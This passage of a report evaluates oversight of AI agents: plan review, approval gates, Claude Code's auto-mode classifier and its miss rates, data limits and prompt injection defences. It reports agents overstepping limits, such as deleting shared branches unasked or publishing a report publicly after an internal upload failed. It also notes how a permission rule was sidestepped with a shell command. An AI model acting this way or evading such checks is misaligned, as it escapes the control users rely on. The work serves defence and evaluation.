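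A harness can enforce the parts of a plan it can turn into limits. Once the manager has removed the dozen early invoices, the harness could hold a list of the other 28, with the supplier, amount and bank account for each, and refuse any payment call that does not match an entry. It could not enforce an instruction to match invoices carefully. The list would also miss payments made through the bank's website, as would any rule about payment calls.

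Magentic-UI only partly enforces the approved plan. Its Orchestrator tracks the current step and returns to the user for approval if it judges that the work needs a new plan. The software guarantees the approval request once it is triggered, but the trigger depends on a model's judgment. Claude Code's auto mode classifier blocks actions that go beyond what the user asked for, which may differ from checking each action against the approved steps. An evaluator can test for the difference by approving a plan that leaves one file alone, then changing the task so that editing that file would make it easier to finish.

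An agent learns things as it works, so a specification should state which changes to the plan it may make without approval. The bookkeeping agent could reorder payments or retry a failed one and record the change. It should pause if it wants to use another system, pay a different account, spend more or take an irreversible step that was not in the plan. The user then needs to see the old step, the new one, the reason for the change and what the agent has already done. Three of the Magentic-UI participants found it excessive to approve a revised plan after requesting the revision themselves. The harness could skip that approval if it can confirm that nothing else changed.

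### What rejection and acceptance rates measure

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic argues from this gap that people scrutinise plans more than permission requests. This is plausible, and the company's separate experiment with paid testers is stronger evidence that people pay less attention when they must approve many requests, an effect called approval fatigue.

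However, the two percentages count different things. A task may have one plan and many permission requests. If a user rejects each request with a probability of 3%, independently of the others, the chance of rejecting at least one of 16 is

$$1 - 0.97^{16} \approx 0.39$$

Someone who sees 16 requests per task would then object at least once in 39% of tasks, as often as someone who reviews one plan per task. Anthropic does not report the number of requests per task.

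When a user rejects a plan in Claude Code, the agent simply keeps planning, and the user can explain what to change. If users rejected each draft with a probability of 39% until they accepted one, they would go through about 1.6 drafts per task (1/0.61), and every task would eventually go ahead.

Several things could explain whatever difference remains. More is at stake in a plan, since a bad approach can waste the whole task, while most single requests are probably for routine commands. A plan may also be easier to judge because it describes the work in ordinary language, whereas a permission request may show a command that the user doesn't understand. The plans may be worse than the commands, or people who use plan mode may have harder tasks or stronger opinions. Anthropic gives no reasons for the rejections, so its figures cannot separate these explanations or show whether the rejected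 plans were the faulty ones. Experts could help answer both questions by rating a sample of accepted and rejected plans without knowing which were which.

Users accept Claude Code's plans less often than one design guideline recommends. Yocco suggests that users should accept more than 85% of plans without editing them, and that a team should review the model if users choose to handle the task themselves more than 10% of the time. Users accept at most 61% of Claude Code's plans, including those they edit first. Yocco attributes his targets to unnamed industry standards and advises adjusting them for risk.

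A high acceptance rate can mean that the plans are good or that nobody is reading them. Suppose two products each show users 100 plans. The first product's plans include 10 faulty ones, and users reject exactly those. The second product's plans include 40 faulty ones, and users notice and reject only 10 of them. Both products have an acceptance rate of 90% and meet the guideline, but users of the second have approved 30 faulty plans.

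The target could also reward vagueness. The four-line bookkeeping plan would probably do well because it gives the manager so little to dispute. As a partial remedy, Yocco suggests hiding the plan and asking test participants to list its steps 10 seconds later. That shows whether they read the plan, but a person can remember every step without noticing that one is wrong.

### Whether people catch faulty plans

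He, Demartini and Gadiraju ran the larger of two relevant controlled studies. They gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight, in a simulated environment with an agent based on GPT-3.5. Three of the agent's initial plans were sound and three were flawed. About half the participants could add, delete, edit or split steps, while the others had to accept the plan unchanged. Separately, about half could correct the agent during execution, making four groups in total.

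Among people who could not edit the plans, only 3% to 21% distrusted the flawed ones, depending on the task and group. Editing did not raise average plan quality, which was 3.8 on a five-point scale without editing and 3.6 or 3.7 with it. It improved the plan for the currency task slightly, from 2.0 to 2.3 or 2.4, but made all three sound plans worse. The agent reached a correct result in 54% of tasks when people could intervene at neither stage, 47% when they could edit only the plan, and 56% when they could intervene at both. These averages did not differ significantly.

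The study probably understates what real users can catch. The participants worked on someone else's tasks for a bonus of five pence per good plan or correct result, so they had no preferences of their own to protect. The flaw in the currency plan also broke a formatting rule they had just learned. Still, most of them trusted wrong plans that looked orderly, and giving them editing tools did not change that.

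In a study by He, Kim and colleagues, 13 staff at an industry research lab repaired plans that could contain errors, once with a basic editor and once with a version that had more advanced tools. All of them used language models at least daily. They reached the correct answer in 71% of tasks with the basic editor and 64% with the advanced one, though the sample is too small to show that the extra tools reduced accuracy. As sessions went on, participants checked less and began to accept results that merely looked plausible.

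Reviewers can help an agent succeed much more often when they know something it does not. Mozannar and colleagues paired Magentic-UI with a simulated user, a language model that had a human-written solution plan for each task, and the success rate rose from 30% to 52%. Help with planning accounts for only part of that gain, because the simulated user could also help during the work and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks.

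### Testing review with seeded faults

The direct way to measure plan review is to give people some plans with known faults and count how many they catch. He, Kim and colleagues built such material to test models, making 1,150 broken plans from 200 sound ones by reversing a known correction, so they always knew the right repair. The *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) includes four types of error that would also work for testing people. For the bookkeeping agent, an evaluator could seed them like this:

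- **Misread goal:** the plan pays every open invoice in the mailbox, not just the 40.
- **Missing task:** the plan leaves out recording the payments.
- **Broken constraint:** the plan pays from an account that the owner has reserved for tax.
- **Illogical order:** the plan marks invoices as paid before the bank accepts the payments.

The list of seeded faults should also include unsafe assumptions, such as trusting bank details in an email. The evaluator should count a catch only if the reviewer identifies or repairs the seeded fault, since people also reject plans for unrelated reasons. The evaluator must also report how often reviewers reject or damage sound plans, because someone who rejects everything would block every faulty plan.

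Seeded faults should be rare, or participants will learn to expect them. Real faults are becoming rare too. When He, Kim and colleagues had models write 200 plans each, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and GPT-5 mini produced five. A reviewer who approved every GPT-5 mini plan would miss all five faulty ones but still be right 97.5% of the time.

The test needs more plans when seeded faults are rare. Estimating a catch rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 seeded plans. If one plan in 20 is seeded, the test needs about 1,920 plans in total, which 96 people could cover by reviewing 20 each. The harness must never run a seeded plan, even if the reviewer approves it.

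The firm should also break down the results by type of fault, because the remedies differ. If reviewers miss that the agent has misread its goal, the plan may need a clearer opening. If they keep approving payments that use bank details taken from emails, the firm would do better to have the harness check every account number than to ask reviewers to read more carefully.

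## Deciding which actions need approval

Before a harness can check account numbers, someone has to decide which tool calls to check and what should happen when a check fails. One way is to list every tool call the agent can make, rate each for reversibility, reach and cost, and then allow it, deny it, or send it to a person or a classifier for review.

### Rating each tool call

Reversibility means whether someone can restore the earlier state, and how quickly. Reach means how many people and systems the action affects, and whether any of them are outside the firm. Cost means the largest loss a wrong call could plausibly cause. For the bookkeeping agent, the owner might draw up this list:

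| Tool call | Reversibility | Reach | Cost of an error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the invoice folder | Nothing to reverse | The firm | Very low | Allow |
| Record a payment in the accounts | A correcting entry fixes it | The firm | Low | Allow, and check a sample each week |
| Email a supplier about an invoice | None once sent | One outsider | Usually low | Send to a classifier |
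| Pay up to £1,000 to an account the firm has paid before | Depends on the bank and the recipient | One supplier | Up to £1,000 | Allow, within a daily total |
| Make any other payment | Depends on the bank and the recipient | One outsider | The whole payment | Send to the manager |
| Change the agent's own limits | Easy, but later payments may have gone out | Every later action | No clear ceiling | Deny |

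The two payment rows use the same tool, so the harness has to check the account and amount in each call. It also has to check the daily total, because 40 payments of £900 would each be under a £1,000 limit but add up to £36,000. Paying invoices never requires changing the agent's limits, so the owner denies those requests outright instead of adding them to the manager's reviews.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), bases risk on how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. Failures are worse where the work tolerates few errors, or where the agent can reach sensitive data, change records or act on outside systems. They are more likely if the agent plans its own workflow, handles complex tasks or reads untrusted content. IMDA also notes that a change to a record may be hard to reverse if it creates an obligation,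 such as a contract. A bookkeeping entry could be hard to reverse if the accounting system automatically sent the supplier a payment date.

IMDA gives the example of Dayos, an automation company that built an agent for its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes and new software releases.

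The question about human review is a useful addition, since there is little point in sending a person more requests than they can assess. But Dayos puts access requests in its lowest tier because it considers every action there fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw access in seconds, but that doesn't undo the disclosure of files someone has already read. The rating should cover the consequences of an action as well as the setting it changes.

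### What official guidance asks for

IMDA recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible, or unusual for the agent, and for any that the user has chosen to check. It lists payments as irreversible. Unusual actions are the hardest to specify because a list of tools does not identify them. For example, a £900 payment to a familiar supplier can look routine even if the supplier normally charges £90. A harness can catch the difference only if it keeps a record of normal behaviour.

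The first version of Singapore's framework, launched in January 2026, already included checkpoints. The announcement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, lists them among the steps that make people accountable for agents. The May revision followed feedback from more than 60 companies and added ways to check whether approvals still work, such as tracking how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond.

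Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI had raised much the same problem three years earlier in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023). They imagined a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and finds that it has bought an expensive plane ticket to Japan. They recommended that users authorise costly or irreversible actions, but doubted that users would have enough context to judge those actions, or enough time if there were many. They left open how to keep users from approving actions without proper review, and suggested minimum review times as one possibility.

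Shavit and colleagues wanted actions that users review only afterwards to be more reversible. They also considered using a second AI system to monitor the agent. It would be faster and cheaper than a person, but a smaller monitor might miss mistakes by a more capable agent, and whatever caused the agent to malfunction might affect the monitor too.

### Gates that can stop an action

An approval request gives control only if the answer changes what the agent can do next. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an effective gate, in which software enforces a reviewer's rejection or correction, from an advisory review, in which the action can still run after a reviewer records a rejection.

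Suppose the bookkeeping agent emails the manager a list of payments at four o'clock and the bank releases them at five. If the manager replies "no" but nobody reads the reply before five, the bank still releases the payments, so the manager's review gave them no control.

An evaluator can test this by refusing a request and confirming that the bank received nothing. The evaluator should also leave a request unanswered, since IMDA recommends denying actions by default when supervisors are unreachable or no approval policy covers a new kind of action. If the manager corrects a payment from £4,000 to £400 before approving it, the harness must send £400. The harness must request approval again if the agent changes the account number after approval.

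Zhou and colleagues find three common arrangements for human oversight. Some products pause before every consequential action, some let the agent act and show the results afterwards, and some let it run until a risk signal, such as an irreversible step, triggers a request for approval. Showing results afterwards counts as an approval step only if the results don't take effect until someone has reviewed them.

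Some gates can work without a person reviewing each action. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in IMDA's case studies, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Secure hardware then blocks any action outside the authorised limits, regardless of the agent's reasoning.

How long an approval lasts also matters. In CodeBuddy, Tencent's programming agent, reading files needs no approval. Permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, but permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project or command. This seems backwards, because a shell command can usually do more damage than an edit. Tencent partly compensates by having CodeBuddy ask again if a command the user has already allowed looks suspicious.

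### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with a classifier. In August 2026 Anthropic made this mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the harness first checks each tool call against an allowlist of tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. It also applies the user's permission rules, except for any broad enough to allow almost any command. It then lets through edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can see and undo them with version control. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, goes to the classifier.

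The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. A fast filter gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, the model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most calls pass the filter, so the slower stage seldom runs.

More than 20 rules describe what to block, such as destroying data, weakening security or changing shared systems. The classifier checks a call against these rules, then against a short list of exceptions, and then against what the user has authorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). Claude finds matching branches on a shared server and tries to delete them. The classifier should block this, because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

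The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls to judge whether an action is authorised. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow an action, and removes tool results because they can contain prompt injections. As a result, if Claude tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether Claude found the job's number in a search or made it up. The classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of overreach when it received everything. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it received only the tool calls, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

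When the classifier blocks a call, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to continue. After three consecutive blocks, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and prompts the user. If Claude Code is running without a user present, the harness ends the process. The agent therefore usually needs only one retry after a mistaken block, but it can't keep attempting dangerous actions indefinitely.

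Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. To carry out one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run it themselves. The classifier also now receives information about whether a project contains unsaved work before it assesses a command that could discard that work.

OpenAI's Codex has its own Auto-review mode. Anthropic commissioned a comparison of the two products, but it covered only prompt injection, so it does not show which is better at stopping ordinary mistakes.

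### How often the classifier is wrong

A gate can block a harmless action or let a dangerous one through, and reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Anthropic measured both kinds of error in early 2026. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5%. Adding the reasoning stage cut that to 0.4%.

Anthropic measured the miss rate on 52 real cases of overreach, in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorised. The filter alone missed 6.6% of them, and the full system missed 17%. The reasoning stage receives only the calls that the filter has flagged, so it can release those calls but cannot catch any that the filter missed. These figures imply that the reasoning stage released about 95% of the harmless calls it received and 11% of the dangerous ones. That trade-off is reasonable for a programmer working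 on a copy of the code, but poor if a single miss could wipe out a customer database.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because it came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The unnoticed actions may be harder for a classifier to recognise too.

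In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good. A product company could reduce the problem by having users name the actions they authorise, though this would bring back some of the interruptions that auto mode removes.

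Later tests suggest improvement, although on different material. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions, and Anthropic responded by giving the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic cautions that the 7% does not apply to real use.

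One customer figure is weaker than it looks. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the classifier does real work without slowing legitimate tasks. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls has a chance of

$$1 - 0.996^{26} \approx 0.10$$

of containing at least one mistaken block, assuming the errors are independent. Only a review of the blocked calls would show how many were dangerous.

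### How well people check permission requests

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts when Anthropic first described auto mode's design, and 97% by August 2026. Like approval rates for plans, these rates alone do not show how carefully people were checking. Finding out what people miss requires showing them requests they should refuse.

In a study by Anthropic, 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor worked on a coding task in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not that it concerned approvals. Anthropic then compared their decisions with auto mode's on the same commands.

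The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Anthropic reports both totals and the number that only one of them caught, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's blocks would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5.2% of the 116 it missed. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116 instead of six. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too, so having a person approve every command is a poor backup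 for the classifier.

Approval fatigue explains only part of the result. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Even early on, the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. Fewer prompts would probably help, but there is no reason in these figures to expect that this alone would make people good at catching dangerous commands. Many testers may not have understood the commands, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. Some of the decline could also reflect differences between testers, if those who approved quickly got through more prompts. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared.

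The testers had nothing at stake, and a developer protecting a live database might read more carefully. On the other hand, knowing they were in an evaluation could have made the testers more careful than usual. The results are therefore good evidence that inattentive approval fails, but weaker evidence of exactly how often it fails in real work. Anthropic also does not report how many different commands it used. If the 1,053 people saw versions of the same few, the 89% figure comes from a small sample of dangerous commands. A full comparison would also include harmless commands, because a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100% of the dangerous ones.

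### Harm in real sessions

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and separately rated how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A harm score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

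These sessions had real stakes, unlike the tester experiment. But the percentages describe only flagged sessions, and the safety systems may flag the two modes at different rates. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious unrequested harm, and the safety systems flagged all 63. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions, the rate of harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because they also flag blocked attempts, the rate would be 2.4%. The gap would be the same as Anthropic's even though both modes were equally harmful.

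The users of the two modes may also differ. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes work themselves, so those who follow the advice will do more of their risky work under manual approval. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, and the gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic reported harm as a share of all sessions or assigned users to a mode at random.

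### An illustration with 1,000 actions

To make the error rates easier to compare, the table applies them to a hypothetical agent that attempts 1,000 actions, five of them dangerous. The number of dangerous actions is an assumption, and the rates come from separate datasets: the tester experiment, Claude Code's normal rejection rate of 3%, and Anthropic's early 2026 tests. The table illustrates how the rates combine and does not predict any product's performance.

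| Gate | Dangerous actions stopped, of 5 | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions stopped, of 995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 0.68 | 4.32 | About 29 |
| Fast filter only | 4.67 | 0.33 | About 85 |
| Filter and reasoning stage | 4.15 | 0.85 | About 4 |

On these assumptions, the person would refuse about 30 actions and still let through more than four of the five dangerous ones. The filter alone would block about 89 actions, only one in 19 of them dangerous. A person sorting through those would soon learn to expect false alarms.

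The full classifier would block about eight actions, roughly half of them dangerous. Someone reviewing only those eight would have much more reason to pay attention than someone reviewing all 1,000. This benefit is plausible but unproven, because neither the experiment nor the flagged sessions measure how well people review only the blocked actions. The benefit also depends on how common dangerous actions are. With one dangerous action in 1,000, the classifier would block about five actions, and only one in six would be dangerous.

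A firm could have a person approve the 992 actions that the classifier lets through. If that person caught 5.2% of what the classifier missed, as the testers did, they would stop one more dangerous action for roughly every 23,000 that the agent attempted.

### When a person should still approve

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions constantly. His objection is that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. If an agent attempted 10 such commands over a year, the chance that at least one would get past the classifier would be

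$$1 - 0.89^{10} \approx 0.69$$

if each had the same independent chance. Willison worries most about prompt injection. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop some attacks involving malicious software packages, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

Lee makes a similar case for least privilege. This could mean giving the bookkeeping agent a bank login that can prepare payments but not release them.

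Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that live services depend on. In its earlier article, it also conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checked every action carefully. People missed more than 86% of dangerous commands in one experiment, but this advice still makes sense if careful review means a few important decisions by someone who understands them, rather than answering prompts throughout a coding session.

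A rough calculation shows how much the quality of the review matters. Asking a person is worthwhile if

$$p \times d \times L > k$$

where p is the probability that the action is dangerous, d is the chance that the person catches it, L is the loss it would cause and k is the cost of the person's time. Suppose one action in 200 is dangerous and a manager's time costs £36 an hour. A 30-second glance costs 30p, and if it catches 13.6% of dangerous actions, it pays for itself only when the loss would exceed about £440. A two-minute check costs £1.20, but if it catches 80%, it pays for itself above £300. The slower check is worth making at lower stakes. If the firm sends the manager only payments to unfamiliar accounts, and one in 20 of those is dangerous, the threshold for the two-minute check falls to £30.

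Whether a person can reach a rate like 80% depends partly on what the request shows. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and a written justification before someone approves or rejects a high-risk action. Tencent adds a plain-language explanation to complex commands, such as a note that a database backup will not modify the original. Jarmak argues that an explanation does little unless it gives the reviewer a practical way to discover that the action is wrong. For a payment to a new account, the manager needs the old and new bank details side by side and the supplier's telephone number from the firm's own records, so that calling to check is easier than guessing.

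Adding some friction to approvals can also help. Jarmak cites an experiment with 199 people in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos made participants think before they could accept an AI's answer, for instance by giving their own answer first. This reduced overreliance, which explanations had not done, but participants disliked the most effective versions. The study predates agents that work for hours at a time, so its results may not apply to them. Firms that try this should reserve it for the few requests with the highest stakes, since people who face it on every request will look for ways to avoid it.

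Like plan acceptance rates, the override rates and response times that IMDA recommends tracking are hard to interpret, because low numbers can mean either careless review or an agent that rarely makes mistakes. Seeded faults can test approvals as well as plan review. The owner could occasionally add payments with altered bank details to the manager's queue, set the harness never to send them, and count how many the manager refuses. If the manager approves most of them, the firm should stop counting that approval as a safeguard and block payments to changed accounts until someone has confirmed the details with the supplier.

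## Limiting what data the agent can read, keep and send

Data rules are needed to stop the bookkeeping agent from reading a payroll letter and quoting it in an email to a supplier, since a harness that blocks payments to unfamiliar accounts does not prevent this. Separate rules cover what the agent may read, what it remembers between tasks, what the provider retains or trains on, and where the agent may send data. Products often group these settings under a heading such as "privacy", but changing one usually leaves the others unchanged. In ChatGPT, turning off memory does not disconnect the user's email account, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. Chats, files and memories that already hold the account's contents also remain after the user disconnects it.

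### What the agent may read

The most dependable way to limit what data an agent can reach is to give it a login that has no access to the rest. For example, the owner can set up a separate mailbox for invoices and give the agent only that mailbox's login. If the agent used a mailbox that also held payroll letters, it could still read them even if it were told to ignore them. Google's *Controls*, a list of security measures for AI systems, treats least privilege (granting only the access a job requires) as an upper limit and recommends narrowing access further for each request, so that an agent filling in a form shares only what the form needs.

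Rules in the harness are weaker because they often cover particular tools instead of the data itself. Anthropic notes that Claude Code enforces its permission rules regardless of the model's instructions. But when the developer Pete Freitag denied it permission to read a file of secrets, the rule covered only the file reader and a few related tools, so a shell command could still fetch the contents. OpenAI warns of a similar gap in connected apps, where restricting what ChatGPT does directly in an app does not necessarily limit what it retrieves from a synced copy of the same data.

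Browser agents differ most in how much of the user's data they can reach from the start. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains that auto browse works in the user's own Chrome and can reach every site where the user is signed in. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a separate computer and has none of the user's existing sign-ins, passwords or history. Claude in Chrome users who want the same separation have to set it up themselves, and Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a browser profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts.

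To test a read limit, an evaluator can put a canary, which is a document containing a made-up phrase, just outside the permitted area. The evaluator then asks the agent to find it by every route it has, including search, connected apps, the browser and the command line. The agent should fail every time. The firm's logs should also show no successful access, because an agent can read a document without mentioning it.

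### What the agent remembers

An agent's memory can include files, signed-in sessions and facts about the user. Claude now carries memories between ordinary chats and Cowork tasks, as Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions* reports. This spares users from repeating themselves, but something they mentioned in a private chat could turn up in a work task.

Users easily overlook signed-in sessions because they don't think of them as memory. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, Gemini's agent saves files from its remote computer and cookies from its remote browser, including those that keep the user signed in. (Google has since renamed Spark "Tasks in Gemini".) If the office manager signs the agent in to the bank on Monday, the agent may still have access on Thursday, when it opens an email from a fraudster.

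Deleting one kind of memory may not delete another. In OpenAI's Atlas browser, deleting all chats leaves browser memories and cookies in place. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI's servers build browser memories by summarising the pages a user visits. They delete the page contents straight afterwards and the summaries within seven days, but the memories drawn from the summaries can last longer. ChatGPT may also share relevant memories with a connected app.

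An evaluator can give the agent an invented supplier code in one task and ask for it in a new one, then delete the memory and ask again. Repeating the question a week later is worthwhile because deletions may not take effect immediately. Google warns that when a user deletes an email or photo from a connected app, Gemini may not reflect the change for days.

### What the provider keeps

Most of the companies' retention periods have exceptions. When someone with a personal Claude account deletes a conversation, Anthropic removes it from its storage systems within 30 days. If the user has allowed training, however, the company may keep de-identified data in its training pipelines for up to five years. It keeps conversations that its safety systems flag as violations for up to two years, and the scores from those systems for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

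Business terms usually restrict providers more than consumer terms do. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days by default, though the exceptions for flagged content still apply. Anthropic does not train Claude on Team and Enterprise conversations, and OpenAI by default does not train on data from business workspaces. If a small firm's owner uses a personal subscription, the consumer terms apply, even if all the firm's data is commercial.

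Gemini users can limit how long Google keeps their chats by turning off a setting called Keep activity, but tasks that use the remote browser or computer require it to be on, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. With the setting off, Google stores new chats for 72 hours and does not train on them unless the user submits feedback. With it on, Google keeps activity for 18 months by default and uses it to improve its services, including by training models. Human reviewers read some of this activity, and Google keeps what they review for up to three years even if the user deletes the original. Work and school accounts may have different terms.

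Browser agents work by looking at the screen, so passwords and screenshots need separate attention. The table compares three agents under the terms their makers published in autumn 2026. The ChatGPT entries are based on OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

| | ChatGPT cloud browser | Gemini tasks | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Separate, in the cloud | Separate and remote, or the user's own Chrome | The user's own Chrome |
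| Passwords | The user types them into a secure form; the model does not see them and OpenAI does not store them | The user takes over and types them into the page; in Chrome, Google's password manager can sign in without showing them to Gemini | 1Password can fill them in without showing them to Claude |
| Screenshots while the user is in control | No stated policy | No promise in the takeover instructions | No stated pause; screenshots capture whatever is visible in Claude's tabs |
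| Sign-ins after the task | Last until they expire or the user clears them | Google saves them, but may delete them automatically | Stay in the browser profile |
| Training, personal accounts | Depends on a setting | On, because tasks require Keep activity | Depends on a setting |
| After the user deletes data | OpenAI deletes files and projects within 30 days, with exceptions; separately saved copies can stay | Chats seen by reviewers stay for up to three years | Anthropic deletes chats within 30 days, with exceptions |

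The gap over screenshots matters because users often take over at the most sensitive moment. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the company's earlier product took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser, and it deleted chats and their screenshots within 90 days. OpenAI has retired that product. The cloud browser's terms protect passwords typed into the secure form but do not repeat the promise about screenshots, so a buyer should ask for it in writing. With Claude in Chrome, Anthropic may keep a copy of the latest screenshot in its record of an automated safety check.

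Retention is the hardest of the four questions to verify. A customer can check settings, or delete something and then export the account's data to see what remains, but it cannot watch a provider erase its backups, so it has to rely on its contract and on independent audits for that. It should also recheck the terms when it changes plan or model. For example, customers with zero-retention agreements must turn retention on to use certain designated Anthropic models.

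### Why the destination matters

An approval request typically shows one action, such as an upload. It may not show what the upload contains or who can see it, which determine whether the upload is routine or a leak. In one session at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Either upload would have completed the same step of the task. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked the second one.

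Anthropic added explicit rules for such cases in 2026. Before Claude pushes code to a repository (a shared store for a project's files), the classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. By default, only the working folder and the repositories already linked to the project count as trusted. An organisation can add its own repositories, storage and web domains, and the classifier treats data sent anywhere else as a possible leak.

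The rules also depend on the kind of data. Confidential business material may go in a private repository, but a repository's being private is never enough to allow passwords or personal data in it. The classifier treats a repository as private unless there is evidence that it is public, which is a less cautious default. Anthropic lets users correct this by naming their public repositories.

The classifier never approves what Anthropic calls hard denials, which include sending code or secrets outside the organisation. An exception or an explicit request can lift an ordinary block but not a hard denial. Even a developer's personal exception can override an organisation's ordinary block, so an employer that wants a fixed limit has to make it a hard denial or put it in the separate permission rules that run before the classifier.

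Both options can miss leaks, so it makes sense to use them together. Anthropic's classifier applies rules written in ordinary prose, which lets it recognise a leak in an unfamiliar form, but it can also misjudge one. Permission rules match exact patterns and don't depend on judgment, but a rule for commands that begin with "git push" misses a push that Claude writes another way. A command in Claude Code prints the classifier's rules, but Anthropic's servers may apply built-in rules that differ from the printed ones. A better check is to have the agent send a canary to an unlisted address that the firm controls and see whether it arrives.

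The test should include less obvious ways for data to leave. In Cowork, an organisation's network limits do not cover web search, web fetching or connected tools such as Claude in Chrome, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*. Even opening a page can disclose data contained in its web address, because the request sends the full address to the site. A rule that covers only emails and uploads would not cover this. OpenAI describes its defences against such leaks in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026).

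### Prompt injection and the origin of data

Anthropic explains in its Cowork guidance that prompt injection needs two conditions: the agent must read content from outside the user's trusted sources, and it must be able to do something harmful. A bookkeeping agent meets both whenever it opens an invoice while it has access to a bank account. The firm can't keep the agent from reading outside content, since invoices come from outsiders, so its data rules have to limit what a successful attack could reach.

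Many products try to detect malicious instructions. Claude's harness, for example, scans incoming content and adds a warning to the model's context if something looks suspicious. Detection helps only if the system recognises the attack. Another approach is to track where each piece of data came from and restrict its use accordingly, even if it looks harmless.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind, called CaMeL. One model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted content, and writes a short program to carry out the task. A second model reads the untrusted content and extracts values from it, but cannot call any tools. An interpreter runs the program, labels every value with its source and with who may see it, and checks the labels before each tool call.

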